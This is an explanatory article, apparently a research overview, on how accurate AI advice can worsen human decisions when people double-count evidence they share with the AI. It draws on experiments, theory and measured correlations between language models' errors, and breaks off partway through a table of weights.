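# When accurate AI advice makes human decisions worse by double-counting shared evidence

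## What it means for AI advice to make a decision worse

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person receives a prediction or recommendation from an AI system and then makes the final decision. For instance, a doctor forms an opinion from a patient's test result, then sees the recommendation of a system that has processed the same result along with the patient's records. Part of the recommendation repeats what the doctor already knows, so a doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion gives the test result too much weight. Treating evidence that shares a source as if it were independent is an error economists call correlation neglect. It leads to double-counting, which can make a person's decision worse even when the advice is accurate on its own. Two papers by a group at MIT and Northwestern University analyze when this happens. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin,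 Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) covers estimates of a quantity, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers yes-or-no decisions.

### Worse than what?

Suppose a doctor working alone reaches the right diagnosis in 70 cases out of 100, the AI alone in 90, and the doctor with the AI in 80. The advice has raised the doctor's accuracy by ten percentage points, although one could report the result as a failure of human-AI collaboration because the pair does worse than the AI alone. That gap is relevant to who should make the decision, but it is no reason to withhold the advice from a doctor who is going to decide anyway.

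Suppose the doctor with the AI gets only 65 cases right. The same doctor would have done better without the advice, which is impairment in the strict sense. A less obvious harm occurs if the hospital replaces the AI with a more accurate one and the assisted doctor then gets 77 cases right instead of 80. The doctor still does better than with no AI, but worse than with the less accurate one. Advice does harm only when the person using it does worse than they would alone or with a weaker AI.

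Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat doing better than the unaided human as the minimum standard for AI assistance. They note that many studies have met this standard, mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could have improved by always following it. Complementarity, where the human with the AI does better than either alone, is harder to achieve, and they give two reasons it may not occur. The human may have too little to add, because the AI is far more accurate and the two tend to make the same mistakes, so no way of combining their judgements would help. Or the human may have something to add but rely on the AI in the wrong cases. Comparing the humans' results with those from a statistical combination of the two sets of judgements helps to tell which reason applies.

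Kong and colleagues divide situations into three regions according to who is most accurate. They call the region complementarity if it is the assisted human, impairment if it is the unaided human, and automation if it is the AI. These names can mislead, because a situation in which the AI is most accurate belongs to the automation region even if the advice makes the human less accurate.

All of these comparisons concern averages over many cases. Good advice will sometimes be wrong, so one case in which it misleads a doctor does not show that it makes the doctor's decisions worse overall.

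### Evidence, odds and precision

A signal is anything a person or an AI has observed or inferred that bears on the question. The prior is the probability one gives to an answer before a signal arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no.

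*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a condition, and a test is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 19 gives 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%, so a person who tests positive still probably does not have the condition. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the prior log-odds of −4.60 plus 2.94 for the test give −1.65.

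For quantities such as a price or a dose, the matching measure is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. When the errors are normally distributed, the precisions of the prior and the signal add, and the posterior estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision. If a prior centred on 100 has precision 1 and a signal of 130 has precision 2, the posterior is centred on 120 and has precision 3.

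Adding a second signal in the same way is correct only if the two signals are independent given the truth, meaning that their errors are unrelated. If they share evidence, adding them counts the shared part twice. A Bayes-rational person subtracts the repetition, but to do that they need to know how often the two sources agree and why. Amin and colleagues therefore doubt that real people manage it.

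### What a signal is worth

How useful a signal is depends on the decision. One fixes a loss, such as the squared error of an estimate or the cost of a wrong treatment, and asks how low the expected loss can go with the signal and without it. Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal S, written v(S), as the largest reduction in expected loss that S permits when someone uses it optimally. The marginal value of the AI's signal A for a human who already holds H is

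v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H),

that is, the value of having both minus the value of what the human has already.

Neither quantity can be negative, but either can be zero even when the signal is informative. In one of Liang's exercises, someone must guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, using a signal that is right 75% of the time. With a second, independent signal of the same quality, the person is still right 75% of the time, although their confidence should change. If the second signal agrees with the first, the guess stays the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is exactly balanced, so neither guess is better than the other.

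### Whom free information can hurt

Free information cannot make a Bayes-rational person worse off on average, because they can ignore it. David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, generalizes this to comparisons between signals. A signal is a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other by adding noise or discarding information. In Liang's statement of the theorem, one signal is a garbling of another exactly when the other is at least as useful in every decision problem and for every prior. The doctor's own evidence is a garbling of that evidence combined with the AI's advice, because discarding the advice leaves the original evidence, so impairment is impossible for a Bayes-rational doctor.

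The guarantee is weaker when a stronger AI replaces a weaker one. Blackwell's order ranks signals taken alone, and a higher-ranked signal can add less to what a person already knows. A strong AI that reads the X-ray the doctor has already read may add less than a mediocre one that reads records the doctor has never opened. In that case, even a Bayes-rational doctor does worse after switching to the stronger AI. Amin and colleagues prove that a more capable AI always helps such a doctor if the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has, stays the same.

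In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) studies people who may not follow Bayes' rule. The paper considers updating rules that "systematically distort beliefs", meaning that the person's posterior is a fixed function of the correct posterior, whatever signal led to it. A rule is Blackwell monotone if a more informative signal never lowers the expected payoff in any decision problem, with the payoff calculated using the correct probabilities. It is strictly Blackwell monotone if, in addition, whenever one signal is strictly more informative than another, the more informative signal gives a strictly higher expected payoff in at least one decision problem. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that make the person's posterior a fixed function of the correct one, only Bayes' rule meets this stricter standard.

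The word "strictly" matters because information can be useless without being harmful. When only two states are possible, a person who updates correctly but refuses to assign a probability below 10% or above 90% is never hurt by more information, though some of it is wasted. The theorem guarantees that extra information will hurt or be useless in some decision, but any particular decision may be unaffected.

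Whether advice makes a decision worse depends on the direction of the error, as a worked example of Whitmeyer's shows. Acting pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, while doing nothing pays 0. The states are equally likely, so acting makes sense only if a signal raises the probability of the good state above 60%. A favourable signal should raise it to 56%. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% will act and lose on average, whereas without the signal they would have done nothing and lost nothing.

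Underreaction is milder. Suppose a person always moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. With a signal whose correct posteriors are 0 and 75%, this person acts on the good news and earns 5 on average. A more informative signal has correct posteriors of 0, 62.5% and 87.5%, all equally likely. The person now wrongly fails to act at 62.5% and earns about 4.6 on average. This is worse than with the less informative signal but still better than with no information. Earlier work that Whitmeyer cites proves that people who underreact are better off with information than without it. For AI advice, "without it" means relying on the belief the doctor held before seeing the advice. A doctor whose earlier belief was correct, and who always moves towards the right posterior but not far enough, may therefore do worse after the AI is upgraded but cannot be impaired.

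*The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that an adversary who knows how a person updates, and can choose the stakes, can make someone who overreacts lose any amount on average but can take nothing from someone who underreacts. This is a worst case, since an AI adviser does not ordinarily set the stakes of the decision.

Correlation neglect falls outside Whitmeyer's main theorem. As *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out, a person with this bias is an ordinary Bayesian as long as there is only one signal. The error appears with the second signal, and its size depends on how much evidence the two signals share, so the same correct posterior can go with different mistaken ones. Outside the class of fixed distortions, Whitmeyer also constructs a rule other than Bayes' law that is strictly Blackwell monotone. Showing that advice harms someone therefore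 requires examining the particular error and decision, not just showing that the person departs from Bayes' law.

### Two flags for a rare disease

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83.1% if the two are independent given the patient's true condition.

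Suppose that treating a sick patient does as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sickness is above 50%. Neither the doctor's signal nor the AI's ever raises the probability to that level by itself, so each alone is worth nothing for this decision. Together they are worth a good deal, because among 100,000 patients, 59 are flagged by both and 49 of those are sick. The AI's marginal value is therefore far above its standalone value. The opposite happens when an AI summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read, since the summary could help a novice but offers the expert almost nothing. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. An AI's benchmark score measures how good it is alone, and is a poor guide to what it will add for a given user.

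The 83.1% figure assumes that the AI's result and the doctor's are independent. Suppose that for some fraction of patients the AI's result repeats the doctor's because both rest on the same test, and that for the rest the two are still independent. The AI's accuracy does not change. The table shows the results for a doctor who assumes independence for every patient, and so takes the probability to be 83.1% and treats whenever there are two flags.

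| Share of patients for whom the AI repeats the doctor's result | True probability of disease after two flags | Sick patients treated, per 100,000 | Healthy patients treated, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 49 | 10 |
| One in ten | 31.9% | 51 | 109 |
| Half | 10.5% | 60 | 504 |
| All | 6.5% | 70 | 999 |

In this example, the AI becomes harmful rather than useful if it repeats the doctor's judgment in just one case out of ten. Healthy patients vastly outnumber sick ones, but when the doctor and the AI made errors independently, they almost never both flagged the same healthy patient. Once the AI sometimes copies the doctor's false alarms, this happens much more often. A Bayes-rational doctor would recognize that a patient flagged by both now has a 32% chance of being sick, would treat nobody, and would do exactly as well as without the AI. A doctor who neglects the correlation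 treats 109 healthy people to reach 51 sick ones. The example is unusually sensitive to repetition because the disease is extremely rare and the decision is all-or-nothing, so the one-in-ten figure should not be taken as typical.

In Amin and colleagues' general account of such cases, the gain from showing someone the AI's advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misuse, so the advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. For squared error and related measures of loss, they prove that the penalty is the average distance, measured by the same loss, between the person's decision and the Bayes-rational one. The same calculation applies to the treatment decision if the score is the number of sick patients treated minus the number of healthy patients treated. With independent flags, the marginal value is 39 and the penalty is zero; with one repetition in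 ten, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is 58. The size of the penalty in practice depends on how people combine reports that share a source, which experimenters have tested directly.

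## Combining reports that share a source

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. Participants, mostly students, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer guesses. Their only information came from four computers, A to D, whose estimates were right on average but had large, independent random errors.

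The control group saw the four estimates themselves. The other group saw A's estimate and three reports from "intermediaries", each of which averaged A's estimate with that of B, C or D. In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which the second group saw as 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can double an intermediary's report and subtract 12 to recover the original number (2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9). The best guess for either group is the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. A participant in the second group who averages the numbers on the screen gets 9.88, which is too high because A's estimate is part of all four numbers.

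Since the two groups had equivalent information, any systematic difference in their guesses had to come from how they handled the shared source. Participants saw the source in a diagram of who reported what, and could start only after passing a quiz in which they worked out intermediaries' reports themselves. They then did ten tasks, with five minutes for each and no feedback.

### How large the error was

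Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect on a scale, χ, from 0 for someone who allows fully for the shared source to 1 for someone who treats the reports as independent. (Correlation awareness, the share of the overlap that a person allows for, is 1 − χ.) A participant's guess is then

guess = average of all four estimates + ⅜ χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three).

Neglect pushes the guess up when A's estimate is high and down when it is low. These errors cancel out over many tasks, but each guess is too close to A's estimate.

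In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction expected from double-counting. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that median neglect was 0.68 in the group with the shared source and 0.05 in the control group. The error cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of average earnings beyond the fixed fee. Tripling the stakes made people think for longer, but median neglect was still 0.65.

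The size of the error varies more than these two figures suggest. Median neglect was 0.39 in a version of the experiment that told participants the prior distribution and changed some other details. It was 0.24 in a version that differed from the original mainly in letting people choose when to move on from the instructions to the quiz. The experiment is good evidence that the error exists, but we can't assume that the 0.68 figure holds in other settings.

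The experiment also did not show impairment. Suppose A's estimate is a person's own evidence and the intermediaries are advisers who have all heard it. If each computer's estimate has an error variance of 1, a person with only A's estimate also has a variance of 1. Ideal use of the three reports lowers it to 0.25, so their marginal value is 0.75. Someone who ignores the overlap completely gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4, which raises the variance from 0.25 to 0.44. This penalty for misuse, 0.19, is a quarter of the marginal value, so that person still does much better with the reports than without them.

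In the task above, the container held 10 items, so the double-counter's estimate of 9.88 was closer than the correctly calculated 7.75. Because double-counting can give the better estimate by chance, it is hard for people to learn from the error. Enke and Zimmermann also ran a market experiment in which 288 people traded assets whose values they had to estimate from the same kinds of reports. Although the traders learned the true value after each round and could watch one another's bids, median neglect in the shared-source markets was still 0.69, and prices were too high or too low in the way double-counting predicts.

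### Who makes it, and what reduces it

The median doesn't show that some participants made nearly the full correction and many made almost none, with fewer in between. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of people to the shared-source group. In the model, about 17% of participants had almost no neglect and little random error, while the other 83% had an average neglect of 0.79. Participants with better school grades and higher intelligence test scores neglected the shared source less. Time spent reading the instructions made no clear difference, and time spent on the tasks made only a small one.

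Most participants could do the arithmetic. In one variant, the intermediaries multiplied single estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, and nearly everyone corrected for that. In another, machines added a known constant to the averaged reports. Participants typically subtracted the constant but still double-counted A's estimate. They didn't generally take numbers at face value, but they had particular trouble with a distortion that came from how several reports were related.

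Neglect disappeared when only two computers and one intermediary remained, but this made the task very easy. The intermediary's report was the average of A's and B's estimates, which was already the right answer, so participants only had to copy it. The result is therefore less encouraging for a person with a single AI adviser than it may seem. A doctor could do the same with an AI's answer only if the AI had all of the doctor's evidence, not just some of it, and combined it correctly with its own.

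Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but added redundant reports. Participants could still solve the problem by copying one number, but neglect rose by about 0.34 on the scale because the extra reports made the shared source harder to notice.

Drawing attention to the source reduced neglect. Participants who switched between tasks with and without a shared source, and were told to watch which kind they were facing, had a median neglect of 0.02. A hint to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do", with no advice on what to calculate, lowered the median to 0.09. Advice to work out the average of the computers' own estimates lowered it to zero.

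These remedies worked in a setting where participants could reconstruct every original estimate. A doctor who knows that an AI used some of the same records usually cannot subtract their influence from its recommendation, because the doctor does not know how much weight the AI gave them. A warning may make the doctor aware of the overlap without revealing its size. Researchers have studied radiologists to see whether professionals make this error with a real AI.

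People also neglect correlation when they invest, although it affects a portfolio's risk. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave participants pairs of investment problems. The correlation between assets differed across the two problems, but participants could build the same set of portfolios in both, so a consistent investor would choose the same returns each time. Participants instead chose very differently, partly because they treated correlated assets as unrelated and partly because they tended to split their money equally between the available assets.

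The format of the information also matters. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect in Investment Decisions*, students and private investors neglected the correlation when they read a description of the joint probabilities, but those who drew sample returns from the same distribution adjusted their portfolios in the right direction when the correlation changed. AI users might similarly benefit from experiencing how often two sources are wrong together, though choosing a portfolio is a different task from judging evidence.

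### Imitators and voters

When people learn from others who have learned from others, the same evidence can enter a judgement many times. Eyster and Rabin (2014), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, work out what a Bayes-rational person would do. Suppose Ann states her belief, Bob and Carol each combine it with their own evidence, and Dan hears all three beliefs. In log-odds, Bob's and Carol's beliefs are each the sum of Ann's evidence and their own, so Dan should add their two beliefs and subtract Ann's. Otherwise he counts her evidence more than once. Eyster and Rabin call this subtraction anti-imitation. With Bob's and Carol's beliefs held fixed, Dan should be less convinced the more convinced Ann is. The Bonn experiment has the same structure, with computer A in Ann's place.

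The correct inference can be counterintuitive. In an example of Eyster and Rabin, three people independently become 60% confident that a claim is true. Three more people see those beliefs, each add their own evidence, and also end up 60% confident. Someone who treats all six as independent multiplies odds of 3 to 2 six times over and becomes about 92% confident. But the first three beliefs together justify only 77% confidence, so each of the later three must have had evidence against the claim to end up at 60%. Once an observer allows for this, the odds that the claim is true are 8 to 27, so it is probably false.

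Failing to account for shared evidence can cause errors that compound over a long chain of people. If each person treats the last two people's beliefs as two independent sources, the early evidence counts double for the next pair, four times for the pair after that, and so on. Eyster and Rabin prove that, if nobody corrects for this repetition, the group has a positive probability of becoming certain of something false, even though some people receive very strong private evidence and everyone uses their own.

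In their medical example, doctors see which drugs earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. In one version, a doctor who has watched 32 others stick with a drug should still abandon it after six failures, because most of the 32 were copying the first. Doctors who treat each prescription as new evidence persist far longer, and under some conditions they almost certainly settle on a bad drug permanently. In the earlier *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin show that people who treat every predecessor's action as independent evidence can be worse off on average than if they had observed no one. The Bonn experiment did not find impairment in this strict sense.

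In *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation*, Levy and Razin (2015) reach the opposite conclusion about elections. In their model, voters choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. The better policy depends on the state of the world, and all voters would agree on it if they knew that state. Each voter leans to one side and receives two pieces of evidence, which are sometimes the same piece twice.

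Suppose each piece of evidence is correct 70% of the time. A voter who leans moderately to the right and receives two reports favouring the left may still vote for the right if they realise that the reports are duplicates, but will switch to the left if they count them as two pieces of evidence. Now suppose 20% of the electorate leans moderately to the right and 20% moderately to the left, and that everyone's two pieces of evidence are duplicates. If these voters recognise the duplication, they all follow their leanings, and the better policy gets half their votes, or 20% of the electorate. If they neglect it, they all follow their evidence, and the better policy gets 70% of their votes, or 28% of the electorate.

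Given their own preferences, the voters who switch are making a mistake, because their evidence is too weak to justify switching. The electorate gains because different voters' mistakes largely cancel out, and the extra weight on evidence counteracts the voters' leanings. Levy and Razin prove that neglecting the correlation raises the better policy's vote share in both states unless the moderate voters lean too heavily to one side. They contrast this with earlier work by Glaeser and Sunstein on groups whose members share information before deciding. Such a group behaves like one person who neglects the correlation, and it can do worse than an individual.

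Neither theory applies directly to a doctor deciding about one patient, because the doctor is not at the end of a long chain of imitators and no crowd of other doctors votes on the treatment. But Levy and Razin's result suggests that giving repeated evidence too much weight can improve an individual's decision if that person would otherwise give it too little.

### What correlated sources are worth

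For one person who consults several advisers, the number of sources and the correlation between their errors determine how large the mistake is. Suppose k sources each give an estimate with error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has k variance terms of σ² and k(k − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

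The average of m independent sources of the same quality would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of independent sources to which the k correlated ones are equivalent. As k grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, five sources are equivalent to 1.47 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to less than 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and noted that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

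Someone who neglects the correlation assigns the group a precision of k/σ². The true precision is smaller by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so they overweight the group by that factor relative to their own evidence. For five sources with a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 3.4. Each added source increases the factor, even though the total information in the group soon levels off.

### Asking several AIs

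For example, suppose a person with no prior consults several AIs. The person's own estimate has an error variance of 1, and each AI's has a variance of 2. The AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another but are independent of the person's. The person weights every estimate by its precision, which would be correct if all the errors were independent.

With one AI, the person's and the AI's errors are independent. The person's estimate gets a weight of two-thirds and the AI's gets one-third, which reduces the error variance to 0.667. With five AIs, the person gives their own estimate a weight of 1/3.5 (29%) and the average of the AIs' estimates a weight of 2.5/3.5 (71%). That average has a variance of 2 × 3.4/5 = 1.36, so the combined estimate has a variance of (1/3.5)² × 1 + (2.5/3.5)² × 1.36 = 0.776. The ideal weights, 58% for the person and 42% for the AIs, would reduce it to 0.576.

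| Number of AIs | Error variance with neglect | Error variance with ideal weights | Error variance the neglectful person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.776 | 0.576 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.167 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 17 | 1.009 | 0.555 | 0.105 |

A second AI helps slightly, but with three or more the person does worse than with one. With sixteen, the person does no better than with no AI, and with seventeen or more they do worse. The person also becomes steadily more confident as AIs are added. With sixteen, they expect an error variance of 0.111, but the true variance is nine times as large.

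The example requires each AI to be much less accurate than the person. As the number of AIs grows, a person who ignores the correlation ends up relying on them almost entirely, and the variance of their average approaches ρ times the variance of one AI, here 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The AIs can make the person less accurate only if this limit exceeds the variance of the person's own estimate, so with these variances a correlation of 0.5 or less would never do so. If each AI were as accurate as the person, ignoring the correlation would waste part of the benefit but could not leave the person less accurate than they would be alone, however many AIs there were and however correlated their errors. These results hold only while the AIs' errors are independent of the person's. If an AI shares evidence with the person who consults it, that AI alone can make the person's estimate worse.

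### How correlated the errors of language models are

Measured correlations between language models' errors are high enough for this to matter. The closest match to the calculation is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so by Clemen and Winkler's formula, answers from 30 models are worth 1.65 independent answers. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

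The correlation is higher for forecasts of future events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. At that correlation, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 models with independent errors. Some of the correlation may come from the events themselves, though. If two forecasters both give a 50% chance to something that then happens, they miss by the same amount even if neither made a mistake.

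Human advisers' opinions can also be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and attribute such agreement largely to experts' use of related information. These figures are not directly comparable with those for models' errors, because accurate experts' opinions would be highly correlated even if their errors were independent.

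When questions have right and wrong answers, researchers usually measure whether models tend to fail on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, six frontier models had an average error correlation of 0.44, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.88 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between different versions of Gemini.

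Model family matters more in *Hidden Clones* (2026), which examines 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. A method that uses the whole pattern of correlations found the 17 models equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives about 1.8, even at the lower correlation. The estimate depends on the method, but both results are far below 17.

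An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 for 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. A standard statistical model based on those averages predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.1% of the first set and 0.5% of the second, but they were all wrong on about 3% of each. The gap remained with only one model per provider.

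When several models get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation to a user. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

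Better models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, measured by how often two models agree when both are wrong. It used two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models. The frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* fit this pattern, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of weaker, openly available models. A weaker model can therefore add more independent evidence than another strong one, although the groups of models with the most independent errors did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

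These correlations determine how much less weight a person should give to agreement among several AIs, but they don't show how much people adjust in practice. Most participants in Bonn double-counted the shared source, even though they had a diagram of it and could have removed its influence exactly. A person who asks three chatbots the same question has no such diagram. To weight the answers correctly, they would need to know the correlation for those models on that kind of question, and the measured values range from 0.07 to 0.82.

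## Estimating a quantity with AI advice

A person who consults a single AI has to allow for the evidence that they and the AI share. Amin and colleagues model this situation for estimates of a quantity, such as a price or a dose. Their formulas show when double-counting that evidence makes an estimate worse than it would have been without the AI, and they imply a limit on how much worse it can get.

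### A common pool of cues

The model starts with a large pool of cues, which are separate pieces of evidence about the quantity. Each cue equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average. The human and the AI each hold some of the cues, and each estimates the quantity by averaging the cues they hold.

The precision of such an average is proportional to the number of cues in it, so the human's capability τ_H and the AI's capability τ_A are their cue counts multiplied by a constant. The prior has precision τ_0, and loss is squared error. If the evidence is used correctly, the expected loss is one divided by the total precision, which is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the human alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone.

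The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human also holds. Suppose a human holds 200 cues and an AI holds 220, with 187 in common. That leaves 13 cues that only the human holds and 33 that only the AI holds. The overlap is 187/220, or 0.85. If 200 cues together have a precision of 1, then the human's precision τ_H is 1 and the AI's precision τ_A is 1.1.

The human and the AI cannot share more cues than the human has, so λτ_A cannot exceed τ_H. In this example, an AI with an overlap of 0.85 can have a capability of at most 1.18, and at that limit it has every cue the human has.

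### Why overlap might stay the same as AI improves

Suppose an AI could learn 1,000 cues, 300 of which a doctor already has. An AI that has learned 100 of the 1,000 at random shares about 30 with the doctor, and one that has learned 800 at random shares about 240. The overlap, as a fraction of the AI's cues, is about 0.3 in both cases. Chance typically shifts it by four percentage points for the weaker AI and by less than one for the stronger.

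Amin and colleagues prove that when the pool of cues is large, the overlap settles at the share of AI-accessible cues that the human also holds, no matter how many the AI draws. Cues may differ in precision as long as no single cue dominates, and the overlap λ is then the part of the AI's precision that comes from shared cues. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a property of the field of work and expect it to stay roughly stable as new generations of AI become more capable.

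The amount of evidence the human and the AI have in common could change if a new sensor gave the AI access to evidence it could not use before, or if the human started paying attention to different things. For example, a doctor who stops reading routine test results because the AI reads them has less evidence in common with the AI.

Random drawing is a more doubtful assumption. Kong and colleagues note that AIs with different training data, objectives or designs may draw on the same pool differently, and the two AIs in their data did differ in overlap. Developers could also train an AI on what people miss. Even without that, an AI may not learn cues in random order. Its overlap with an expert will start high and fall if it learns widely documented facts first, but will rise if it starts with patterns in large datasets and only later learns what experts know.

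An AI upgrade can be harmful if it raises the overlap. For example, suppose a human has τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and an AI has a capability of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.3. The AI then improves to a capability of 1 by learning only things the human already knows, which raises the overlap to 0.58. The AI's own expected loss falls from 0.625 to 0.500. But by the formulas below, the human's expected loss rises from 0.438 to 0.462 if they neglect the overlap, and from 0.433 to 0.441 even if they are Bayes-rational. The AI has as much evidence that is new to the human as before, but its average now includes more evidence the human already has.

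### The value of the advice and the penalty for misuse

For squared error, the rule that the gain from advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misuse becomes

gain from the AI = v(A | H) − average of (d* − d)²,

where d is the person's estimate and d* is the estimate a Bayes-rational person would make from the same signals.

The proof splits the person's error into the Bayes-rational error and the gap between d* and d. Since d* is the average true value given the signals, its error is uncorrelated with anything calculated from those signals, including the gap. The average squared error is therefore the Bayes-rational loss plus the average squared gap. This identity holds for any misuse of advice, not only correlation neglect.

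To find the marginal value in the cue model, Amin and colleagues remove the part of the AI's estimate that repeats the human's. If H and A are the two estimates, (A − λH)/(1 − λ) is an estimate whose error is independent of the human's. Its precision is

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H),

and a Bayes-rational person who has both estimates has an expected loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_new). For an AI of a given capability, the marginal value is lower when the overlap is greater or the human is more expert.

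In the example with 200 and 220 cues, τ_new is 0.121. The AI's 33 new cues have a precision of 0.165, but even a Bayes-rational person cannot recover all of that precision from two averages.

### When neglecting the overlap does harm

The neglectful person in the model knows how precise each source is but treats the AI's error as independent of their own. They average the prior mean, their own estimate and the AI's estimate with weights τ_0/T, τ_H/T and τ_A/T, where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

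If the errors were independent, the expected loss would be 1/T. But the shared cues give the human's and the AI's errors a covariance of λ/τ_H. With weights of τ_H/T and τ_A/T, this adds 2 × τ_H × τ_A × (λ/τ_H) / T², so

expected loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The neglectful person expects a loss of 1/T and overlooks the second term. Part of that term is the value of nonexistent evidence that the person thinks they have. That part is not a penalty for misuse, because a Bayes-rational person could not achieve a loss of 1/T either.

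Comparing this loss with 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) shows when the advice helps. The neglectful person does better with the AI than without it if

τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps, however weak, because more of its cues are new than repeated. Above one half, the AI makes the person's estimate worse unless its capability exceeds the threshold, which rises with the overlap.

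The same reasoning shows when the AI would do better alone. The precision of the shared cues is λτ_A, and the loss formula would be the same if the AI were making the decision and the human were the adviser. Let q be the share of the human's cues that the AI holds, which equals λτ_A/τ_H. The AI alone then does better than the person with the AI if

τ_H < (τ_0 + τ_A)(2q − 1).

This can happen only if the AI holds more than half of the human's cues. If the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves, q rises in proportion to τ_A. Solving for τ_A gives the automation threshold of Amin and colleagues:

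τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / (4λ).

There are three patterns as capability grows. With low overlap, the human with the AI is most accurate at first, and later the AI alone is. With intermediate overlap, there is an initial stage in which the human does best alone. With high overlap, the human with the AI is never the most accurate, and the best choice passes directly from the human alone to the AI alone. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is

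1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H)),

which is 0.75 when τ_0 = τ_H = 1. The table gives the ranges of AI capability for three levels of overlap in that case.

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

### A better AI that makes the estimate worse

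The last row includes a case in which the AI is more accurate than the human, yet its advice makes the human's estimate worse. With τ_0 = τ_H = 1, an overlap of 0.85 and an AI capability of 1.1, the expected loss is 0.500 for the human alone and 0.476 for the AI alone. If the human receives the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap, the loss is 0.517. If the human used the same estimate ideally, the loss would be 0.472. In the identity, the marginal value of the advice is 0.0284, but the penalty for misusing it is 0.0456.

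The weights show where the error lies.

| | Prior | Own estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who neglects the overlap | 32% | 32% | 35% |
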